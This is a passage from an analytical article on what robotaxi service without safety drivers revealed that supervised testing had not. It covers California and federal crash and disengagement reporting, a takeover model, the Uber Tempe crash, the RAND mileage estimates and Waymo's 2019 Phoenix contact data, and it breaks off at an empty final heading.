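# What robotaxi service without safety drivers revealed that supervised testing had not

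## What changed when robotaxis began driving without safety drivers?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated system of sensors, computers and software. The system steers, brakes, monitors the road and responds to other traffic without human help, but only within set conditions. Companies spent years testing these cars on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who could take control at any moment. They then began removing the safety driver, first for occasional rides and later for a daily paid service.

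Supervised testing produced a record of miles, crashes and interventions, and driverless service has since produced a much larger one. Which failures in driverless service were predictable from the supervised record? Which would have been predictable with better analysis or more miles, and which would not have been at any mileage? The failures include crashes, driving errors that cause no crash, and cars that stop and block traffic. A fleet may have few failures of one kind and many of another, and public records cover some kinds better than others.

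### The safety driver's jobs

A safety driver supervises the software that drives the car. At Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, the software handles the route, the path and the controls, while the safety driver monitors the car and its surroundings and takes over if a dangerous conflict develops (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for automated cars in the state. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules gives test drivers a similar task. They must watch the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system drives.

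A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual driving, and a takeover is one that the safety driver initiates. Only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements are related to safety, according to Schwall and colleagues, but those few can prevent crashes that would otherwise have been recorded.

A safety driver takes over when equipment fails, interprets confusing scenes and moves the car if it gets stuck. Without one, the company has to divide this work among software, remote staff and crews on the road.

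When the brakes or steering fail, a driverless car has to detect the fault and stop safely by itself, whereas a human in an ordinary car can still try to work them by hand and foot. Waymo therefore specifies duplicate braking and steering actuators and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the car's response depends on the fault and the traffic. After a mild fault, the car may drive on to a side street and wait for roadside assistance, but after a total failure, low-level computers apply the brakes.

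Engineers call the resulting stopped state a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, it only has to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue, so a car stopped in a traffic lane can qualify.

Remote assistants make some of the judgments that a safety driver used to make. Waymo's staff can send a car information and direction when it meets something it cannot interpret, but the automated system still performs the whole driving task. Webb and colleagues state that Waymo does not drive its cars by remote control. The cars also do not depend on a constant connection. A remote assistant therefore cannot replace a safety driver who is ready to brake in the last second before a collision.

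California's 2026 rules also distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant may advise the car, give it a new goal or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

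If advice does not get the car moving, someone may have to retrieve it. California now uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and stays there until someone retrieves it or drives it away, either on the scene or remotely. During supervised testing, a safety driver was already in the driver's seat to drive it away.

### From supervised testing to paid service

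Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It made its first driverless trip on public roads in Austin, Texas, in 2015, though the vehicle and operating conditions differed from those it used later. It started carrying passengers in the Phoenix area in 2017, and by early 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week there. Schwall and colleagues count 5 to 10 percent of those rides as driverless. By September 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles, but only 74,000 of them without a safety driver. In October 2020 it opened the driverless service in Phoenix to the general public.

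Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors, started later and in denser traffic. It sent out cars with nobody at the wheel in late 2020. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. In August 2023 the commission approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise and, at the same meeting, allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in the city.

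On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had struck first, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

Until April 28, 2026, California did not require either company to drive a minimum number of supervised miles before removing the safety driver. On that date, the state adopted a fixed sequence of supervised testing, driverless testing and commercial deployment. For ordinary cars, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 test miles in each phase.

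Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles, which it calls "rider-only" miles, through June 2026, by its own count. That is more than 3,600 times its total as of September 2020. Phoenix accounted for 92.1 million of those miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million.

Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles and service in 15 metropolitan areas. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

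### The public records

Until 2026, every company that tested automated cars in California had to file an annual disengagement report. The legal definition of a disengagement was narrower than Waymo's, which includes every switch to manual driving. Under the state's former regulations, a disengagement counted when the system detected a failure or when safe operation required the safety driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, it counted when safety required the system to be deactivated. Companies had to explain each event in plain language and say whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, they also had to report each vehicle's monthly automated mileage.

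These disengagement reports covered testing permits both with and without a safety driver. Of the more than 9 million test miles that companies logged in the year to November 2025, the California State Assembly lists 4.192 million as driverless. But the reports excluded cars run under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service, because companies had to report disengagements only during testing.

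The 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports. The California DMV argues that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary interventions. That description doesn't quite fit the old definition, which covered only failures and safety-related takeovers, though companies decided which takeovers were necessary for safety.

In their place the state now collects several narrower counts:

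- system failures that made a safety driver take over;
- hard braking on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more, during testing only;
- immobilizations of driverless cars, with the number of minutes each lasted and whether the car blocked emergency vehicles;
- total miles traveled.

Before this change, the DMV learned of immobilizations only from social media and the news. There was also no separate, regular report for driving errors that caused no crash. Since 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must normally send to the DMV within 72 hours.

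Companies report collisions separately. *Reporting Collisions*, a former section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies with either kind of testing permit to report within 10 days any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. Companies in commercial service had no such duty to the state, although the California State Assembly notes that the DMV received their crash data anyway. The new rules extend the duty to every permit holder and adopt the federal format.

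That format comes from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in June 2021. The order applies nationwide to both supervised and driverless cars, and covers any crash in which the automated system was engaged at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. A robotaxi can count as "involved" without touching anything, for instance if someone alleges that its braking contributed to a collision between other vehicles.

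NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, changed which crashes companies must report. They have five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to a hospital, if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, and only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object. The earlier version covered all crashes of automated driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). If another driver nudges a stationary robotaxi and leaves a $300 scratch, the company no longer has to report it, though it must still report a robotaxi nudging another car. Counts of minor crashes from before and after the change therefore can't be compared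 directly.

The federal crash report form separates supervised from driverless operation through a field for the type of driver or operator, which distinguishes a person inside the vehicle from a remote one. The form is less clear about what remote people do, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to distinguish those who control the vehicle directly from those who only assist it. Companies may also ask the agency to withhold the crash narrative and whether the car was inside its approved conditions.

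Recall filings can document driving errors that never caused a crash. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or driving software must recall them, and federal regulations give it five working days to file a report. The report must describe the defect, the number of vehicles, the chronology of events that led to the decision, and the remedy, which for a robotaxi is often a software update. Manufacturers do not have to separate supervised incidents from driverless ones, though the chronology may make this clear.

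### Rates and comparisons

A crash count means little without the distance driven, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. Researchers have to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company. They can then calculate incidents per million miles by dividing the number of crashes of a given kind by the millions of miles driven. Three crashes in six million miles, for example, is a rate of 0.5. The rate is erratic when the mileage is small. Over 74,000 miles, one crash would give a rate of 13.5 per million, and no crashes would give a rate of zero.

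Miles also differ in difficulty. The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, hours and weather in which a company has approved its system to drive. Waymo's driverless domain near Phoenix in 2019 and 2020 included roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour at any time of day, but excluded heavy rain and dust storms.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires a benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human-driven cars on comparable roads in the same places. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo uses a benchmark of 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo calculates the benchmark from police-reported crashes and passenger-vehicle mileage, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts as two, because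 the mileage includes both cars.

Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even fairly minor ones. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It does not adjust the rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, and it acknowledges that reporting habits may vary by city.

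## What does a safety driver's takeover keep out of the record?

A crash rate from supervised testing measures the software and the safety driver together. Suppose another car pulls out of a side street in front of a test car, and the software brakes late. The safety driver brakes harder, and the cars miss each other. The log contains a takeover, with its time, place and sensor data, but no collision, and nobody has observed whether the software would have stopped in time on its own.

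The same log also contains many takeovers that prevented nothing. Schwall and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The safety driver can tell that the pedestrian does not mean to cross, so they take over and resume speed. A simple count of takeovers does not distinguish this from the near miss at the junction.

### A simple model

Let r be the rate at which hazards arise that would end in contact if nobody intervened, and let q be the share of them that the safety driver prevents. Then:

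- the observed contact rate is r(1 − q);
- the rate of takeovers that prevented a contact is rq.

If hazards that would end in contact without a takeover arise at a rate r of 1 per million miles, and the safety driver prevents a share q of 0.9, the driver keeps most contacts out of the record. Waymo's supervised cars drove about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019. Over that distance, the same software on the same roads would average about 6.1 contacts without the driver and 0.6 with the driver. With the driver, there is a 54 percent chance that the whole test ends without any contact.

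The log includes the takeovers that prevented contact, but they are hard to find among the rest. In Waymo's 2019 data, simulation showed that 27 disengagements would have led to contact and more than 99.9 percent would not, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements in all. To identify the 27, a company has to reconstruct what the software would have done next, as Waymo did by replaying disengagements in simulation.

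A count of contacts cannot separate r from q. An observed rate of 0.1 per million miles fits the example above, but also r = 0.2 with q = 0.5, or r = 10 with q = 0.99. Without the driver, the contact rates of these three systems would differ by as much as a factor of 50. Driving ten times as far would measure the 0.1 more precisely but still would not separate r from q.

The value of q also depends on the type of conflict. A safety driver can brake for a car that runs a stop sign, but can do little about one that hits a stationary robotaxi from behind. Schwall and colleagues list 14 actual and two simulated rear-end collisions, compared with one actual and 14 simulated angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions. (The contrast is approximate because one of the actual rear-end collisions involved a driverless car, and two simulated outcomes in the full data set replaced milder contacts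 that really happened.) Removing the safety driver should therefore change the mix of crashes as well as their number.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

Supervision can also fail outright. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. A safety driver was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

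The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the software to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognized an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

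At that point Uber's design relied on the safety driver. The software delayed braking for one second, without alerting her, to avoid braking hard for false detections. After that second, it would brake at its permitted maximum only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she had looked down toward the center console 34 percent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

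If she had done so, Uber would have logged one more takeover. There was little sign of the problem in the company's earlier collisions. From September 2016 to March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car didn't hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. (In one, the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car, so a takeover can also add a collision to the record.) Yet Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during automated driving, and the company trained them for it. Engineers could have found the weakness by examining the software's design or how it behaved around those jaywalkers.

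The crash is weaker evidence of what a driverless version would have done, because Uber had built its system around a human who could brake. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, citing interference between the two systems. Volvo later simulated its braking system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A company preparing to remove the safety driver would need such protection in the car, and adding it would lower r.

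The share of would-be contacts that the safety driver prevents, q, also varies. People are worse at noticing failures in automation that seldom fails, a tendency the NTSB calls automation complacency. Suppose better software halves r, the rate of contacts that would occur without a safety driver, from 1 to 0.5 per million miles, but the driver's attention slips and q falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The contact rate recorded in testing then rises from 0.1 to 0.15 per million miles, even though the software has improved.

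Staffing and oversight also affect q. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the video from its cabin cameras. Waymo says it continually monitors its safety drivers for drowsiness. The two companies probably had different values of q, but no one could work out either value from the crash counts alone.

### Hidden failures and rare ones

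A failure can also be missing from a test record because the cars have not driven far enough to encounter it. Two formulas show how much a given mileage can rule out.

Suppose events occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent gives λn = −ln(0.05), which is about 3, so λ is about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after n miles without an event, known as the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, n miles would pass without an event less than 5 percent of the time.

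The upper bound is 0.49 per million miles after 6.1 million clean miles, but 60 per million after 50,000 miles, California's minimum for each test phase. The higher figure is about nine times the human benchmark that Waymo uses for injury crashes in San Francisco.

The bound applies only to the system that produced the record. In the worked example, a company that finished its 6.1 million miles without a contact could correctly claim a rate below 0.49 per million for the car with its safety driver. Without the driver, the same software would have a rate of 1 per million, about double the bound. To bound r itself, the company would have to divide 0.49 by 1 − q, which gives 4.9 per million but requires knowing q.

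The second formula, 1 − exp(−n/m), gives the chance of seeing at least one event in n miles if such events occur on average once every m miles. The chance is 63 percent when n equals m and 95 percent when n is three times m. The table gives this chance for California's minimum, Waymo's supervised miles in Phoenix in 2019, and Waymo's driverless total through June 2026.

| Average distance between events | Chance of at least one in 50,000 miles | In 6.1 million miles | In 271.3 million miles |
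|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 5% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 million miles | 0.5% | 46% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 million miles | 0.05% | 6% | 93% |
| 1 billion miles | 0.005% | 0.6% | 24% |

These figures assume that nobody prevents the event. If a failure would cause a contact once every million miles on average, but a safety driver prevents 90 percent of those contacts, they occur once every 10 million miles instead. The chance of seeing at least one in 6.1 million miles then drops from 99.8 to 46 percent. In a list of collisions, a failure that safety drivers usually catch looks the same as one that rarely happens. The takeover log can help tell them apart because only a failure that has already happened leaves a trace there.

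### How many miles would be enough?

The best-known estimate comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. It uses national rates for human drivers to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to meet three standards of proof, each with 95 percent confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
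|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the rule of three. The second row's figure is much higher because precision depends on the number of events observed. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The bottom row is for a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

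Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the distance required if no one is killed. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's in October 2026, would need less than four months. Waymo's driverless total is already close to 275 million miles, but a record with one death would require about 435 million.

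Fleets can now cover distances that were out of reach in 2016, but Waymo has covered most of that distance after removing the safety driver. The conclusion about proof before release therefore still holds for deaths. It was always weaker for crashes in general, because a few million miles can set a useful bound on the crash rate.

RAND's calculations address the rarity of failures and depend on those failures being countable. If a safety driver prevents a fatal crash, the death it would have caused is left out unless an analyst adds it. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can study a takeover afterward to assess what the car would have done, but their formulas do not account for errors in that assessment.

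Later work has questioned both the number of miles and their value. The total depends on the chosen target. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the same zero-failure reasoning with a stricter target and a safety factor of two, and gets 844 million miles. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) argues that a large total can be deceptive, because repeated miles on quiet, familiar roads soon stop adding information. Uber's experience supports this, since its test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

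Another reply is that the evidence for safety need not come from road miles alone. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the confidence an assessor already has from design checks and simulation. The assessor might be 90 percent confident that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal. They make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence, then calculate how much a road record should raise confidence in a less demanding target.

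If there is 90 percent prior confidence that a car has met the goal of a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence that the car at least matches human drivers. With 50 percent prior confidence, it requires about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. (Their "confidence" is the probability that the rate is low enough, whereas RAND's describes how often a worse system would pass the test.) The lower requirement is valid only if the 90 percent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest partly on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify more thoroughly than machine-learning software.

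They also question RAND's assumption of a constant failure rate, since companies update the software and move cars to new places while the miles accumulate. And they argue against projecting a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety. One reason, under the takeover model, is that disengagements can become rarer either because the software has improved or because safety drivers have come to trust it.

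*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents RAND's estimate as the reason developers turned to simulation and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys certain rules. In one formal model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car's planning decisions provably never create a dangerous situation as long as the stated assumptions hold. But a proof about planning would have helped little in Tempe, where the software had misclassified the pedestrian.

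### Four kinds of failure

The failures that matter after the safety driver leaves fall into four kinds, and more supervised miles would help with some much more than others.

Short conflicts, in which another road user cuts in or fails to yield, are the easiest to predict because the outcome is settled within seconds. In four of Waymo's simulated contacts, a car tried to pass on the right while the robotaxi was slowing for a right turn. Each time the safety driver took over, and in simulation the software went on to turn into the other car's path. More supervised miles help here if the company replays its takeovers, because every replay adds evidence about r. The result still depends on how the simulation models other people. A distracted driver might hit the robotaxi where the simulated driver brakes in time.

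Other failures are too rare to show up reliably in the test mileage. Schwall and colleagues state that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often severe-injury crashes occur. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an event that happens once every 100 million miles on average, a fleet must drive 300 million miles, more than Waymo's entire driverless total through June 2026. The software would change many times over that distance. Waymo therefore also tests severe conflicts in simulation and on closed courses, where engineers can stage them.

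Some behavior begins only after a safety driver would have taken over. A safety driver who feels an impact will normally take control, so supervised testing seldom shows what the software would do next. In October 2023 a Cruise car with no safety driver dragged a pedestrian after the initial collision. The failure was also rare, and Cruise estimated that it would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. But even a much longer supervised test might never have shown it, because for behavior of this sort q is close to 1 and r(1 − q) stays near zero at any mileage.

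Replaying takeovers does not necessarily fill this gap. Waymo's 2019 simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover and did not explicitly model any second collision. The company reasoned that no later impact was worse than the first in 99 percent of police-reported collisions between vehicles and 95 percent of fatal ones. By those figures, a later impact was worse in one fatal collision in 20. To study what the software does next, engineers have to keep it running past the point of takeover, in longer simulations or on a closed course with dummies.

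Finally, some effects appear only with an empty car or a large fleet. A company can use supervised tests to count how often a car would have failed to finish its trip without the safety driver, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes tracking incomplete trips both on the road and in simulation. More supervised miles would make that count more precise, but they would not show how long an empty car blocks a lane while it waits for a crew, or what happens when hundreds of cars need remote assistance at once. A company can rehearse parts of this by telling safety drivers to leave a stopped car alone, or by overloading its remote staff in a drill. Waymo's policy was to start driverless service in a small area with few trips and expand gradually, which limits how much disruption an unexpected failure can cause.

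## What did Waymo's testing with safety drivers predict?

In October 2020, weeks after opening its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public, Waymo released a list of every time one of its cars had touched anything during supervised testing there in 2019. The list, compiled by Schwall and colleagues, also includes simulated contacts from replays of the safety drivers' takeovers. It remains the most complete public record of supervised testing.

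The data cover 6.1 million supervised miles from 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020, all driven by Chrysler Pacifica minivans in the suburbs east of Phoenix. Waymo used a full calendar year of supervised driving to even out seasonal differences, and left out 2020 because the pandemic had changed the traffic. It extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include its only driverless collision up to then.

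Waymo counted supervised miles only in the operating domain where it also ran driverless cars, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour. The record is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting driverless service in the same suburbs, but a poor one for freeways or downtown San Francisco.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes "simulated deployments", which estimate how the system would perform in a given operating domain without a driver. Waymo can run new software on old driving logs from start to finish, which covers many miles quickly. It can also test the software on the road with a safety driver and simulate only what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The 2019 record comes from road testing, so the software under test drove almost all of the miles on the road.

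### How Waymo replayed a takeover

To replay a takeover, Waymo's engineers give a simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The driving software continues from there, and the simulator calculates the car's path over the next few seconds.

For the 2019 results, Waymo used the software version running in the car at the time. The latest version would probably have scored better, but engineers had already used these takeovers to improve it, so the score would have been misleading.

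The simulator then checks whether the car's new path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap does not prove that they would have collided, because the other road users were reacting to what the safety driver did. For example, if the safety driver overrides the software's braking and keeps up speed, the driver behind has no reason to slow down. When the simulator replays the scene with the software braking, the recorded car behind may appear to drive through the robotaxi.

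Where there is an overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with a simulated reaction. The simulated person reacts to something unexpected after a delay, then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated these models on collisions and near-collisions from naturalistic driving studies, which record people's everyday driving. It has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different situations, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction.

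If the paths still meet, the event is a simulated contact. Waymo grades its severity from what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle. It uses four classes from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics. Waymo expects no injury in class S0. In S1 there is at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse, and S2 and S3 cover more serious harm, up to critical injuries. Waymo also splits S1 by whether an airbag deployed, or would be expected to deploy, in any of the vehicles.

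### The 47 contacts

The full list has 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, none of them in the two highest severity classes. The last three columns of the table divide the same 47 contacts by severity.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | S0 | S1, no airbag | S1, airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled, usually at a junction | 1 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
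| Pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

These counts follow Schwall and colleagues' table. Their text differs from the table by describing all ten sideswipes as simulated and implying four actual rear-end collisions of class S1 instead of three. The totals are the same in both.

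In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo car, and in at least ten of them the relative speed was below 6 miles per hour. The simulated contacts were mostly at junctions and tended to be more severe. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 13 were in class S1, compared with four of the 18 actual contacts.

The Waymo car ran into another vehicle or moved into its path in seven of the simulated contacts, but in none of the 18 listed as actual. In four of the seven, it turned right across a car that was trying to pass on the right. In two others, it was changing lanes, and in one of those the car coming up alongside was traveling more than 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. In the seventh, a driver cut in and braked hard for no visible reason, and the simulated Waymo car hit the other car at 1 mile per hour.

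The replays showed the same right-turn conflict four times, although the actual contacts gave no sign of trouble with right turns. Engineers could therefore work on the problem before removing the safety driver.

### An oncoming left turn

The most severe of the 47 contacts, which Schwall and colleagues label Event H, was simulated. A Waymo car was driving straight toward a junction with traffic lights when an oncoming driver turned left across its path without the right of way, and the safety driver took over.

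In the replay, the software began braking just before the car entered the junction. It reached full braking and cut the car's speed by 12 miles per hour, but the vehicles still collided. Waymo used the vehicles' masses, speeds and collision angle to predict that airbags would deploy and to place the crash near the boundary between S1 and S2.

This replay predicts that the software would brake fully in such a conflict, but too late to avoid a crash. It does not show that an ordinary driver would have done better. Schwall and colleagues point out that Waymo's safety drivers have good driving records and extra training, and can give their full attention to watching for conflicts.

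Four other simulated contacts were severe enough that an airbag would be expected to deploy. In one, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the software slowed the Waymo car from 44 to 31 miles per hour before impact. In two more, a car pulled out of a commercial driveway from behind an obstruction. In one of these, the software cut the speed by 23 miles per hour and began to swerve, but in the other it had too little time to slow much.

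The fourth was a head-on collision with a car going the wrong way late at night. The software stopped the Waymo car in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Here Waymo did not simulate an evasive reaction by the other driver, because it assumed that they were badly impaired or tired and would have stayed on the path they actually took.

A safety driver could not prevent every crash of this severity. One motorist ran a red light at 36 miles per hour and collided with a Waymo car that had a safety driver on board. Another, traveling more than 20 miles per hour over the limit, hit a supervised Waymo car from behind.

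### From counts to a prediction

Schwall and colleagues' counts imply a forecast for driverless service, though the researchers did not publish one. The cars had 20 real contacts, 19 of them with a safety driver on board. (The researchers classify two of those 19 as simulated because the simulated replay came out worse than the real event.) Those 19 amount to 3.1 contacts per million supervised miles. Adding the 27 that safety drivers prevented gives 46, so the predicted rate for the same software without safety drivers is 7.5 per million miles.

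Under the takeover model, safety drivers prevented about 59 percent of contacts. They prevented a far higher share of angled collisions than of rear-end ones, so adding the prevented contacts to the actual ones lowers the rear-end share from 78 to 34 percent and raises the angled share from 6 to 32 percent.

| Supervised testing in 2019 | Number, with prevented contacts added | Predicted rate per million driverless miles | 95 percent range from chance alone |
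|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 46 | 7.5 | 5.5 to 10.1 |
| Contacts with an airbag deployed or expected | 7 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| Contacts of class S2 or S3 | 0 | Not estimable | Up to about 0.5 |

The last row leaves open a severe crash as often as once every 2 million miles.

The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to test the prediction. At the predicted rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, the chance of at least one contact was 39 percent. There was one, in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind as it slowed down, and the striking car's airbags deployed. The chance of a crash that severe was about 7 percent, but one crash is weak evidence that the predicted rate was too low.

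The list includes no contact, actual or simulated, in which a Waymo car left the road, rolled over, hit a fixed object, or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. These kinds of crashes account for about 60 percent of fatal crashes on comparable urban roads.

The absence of crashes in which the car left the road, rolled over or hit a fixed object suggests more strongly that Waymo's mix of crashes differed from that of human drivers than the absence of crashes in which it struck a pedestrian or cyclist. The first group makes up 20 percent of police-reported crashes on those roads. If Waymo's 47 contacts had the same mix, the chance of having none from that group would be 0.8 to the power of 47, or less than one in 10,000. Striking a pedestrian or cyclist makes up only 2 percent of police-reported crashes, so the chance of having none would be 0.98 to the power of 47, or 39 percent. Both calculations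 are rough, because Waymo's list includes light touches that nobody would report to the police.

### What the replays could miss

More than half of the 46 predicted contacts come from simulation, and for the published results Waymo gave each road user a single fixed reaction. If a typical driver would have braked in time in each of 100 takeovers, the simulation would show no contacts. But if one driver in ten would have been looking away, about ten contacts would be expected. The simulation can also count a collision that an unusually alert driver would have avoided. Close calls are more common than collisions, so the undercount is probably the larger error.

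Waymo could have done this differently. In a report to California's DMV, Waymo (2016) described a simulator that could create thousands of variations on a single takeover by changing the timing, speeds and angles. By 2020 the company was also using models with a range of human reactions. Schwall and colleagues chose the fixed model for simplicity and transparency, and suggested using probabilities as a possible improvement.

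Waymo simulated a person's reaction only after finding that the robotaxi's new path overlapped with that person's recorded path. Simulating reactions could therefore remove a contact from the list but could not add one, such as a driver swerving to avoid the braking robotaxi and hitting it anyway.

The simulation could have missed many contacts even with a low error rate, because the replays covered so many disengagements. If it wrongly predicted no contact in one in 1,000 of the more than 27,000 disengagements, it missed at least 27 contacts, as many as it found. Most disengagements are routine, so the true error rate may be much lower, but no published figure shows whether it is.

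The absence of collisions with fixed objects may partly reflect how the replay checked for collisions. Schwall and colleagues describe a check for overlap between the robotaxi's path and the positions of other "agents", meaning road users. They mention static objects when describing how severity was graded, so Waymo may have checked for them in some other way. If it did not, the replay would have treated a takeover just before the car hit a gate, a traffic cone or debris as harmless. The list of actual contacts includes contact with any object, but a safety driver was there to prevent those contacts.

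The replays also leave out second impacts. For severe crashes, Waymo relied on other tests, including thousands of simulated emergencies in which it compared the software's response with that of a model human driver. In a later study, Waymo simulated its software in reconstructed fatal crashes. When the software replaced the driver who was responding to someone else's action, 8 percent of the simulations ended much as the real crash had, all with another vehicle hitting the car from behind. Waymo cautioned that it had only police reports and that the software's performance might vary.

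### How outsiders read the figures

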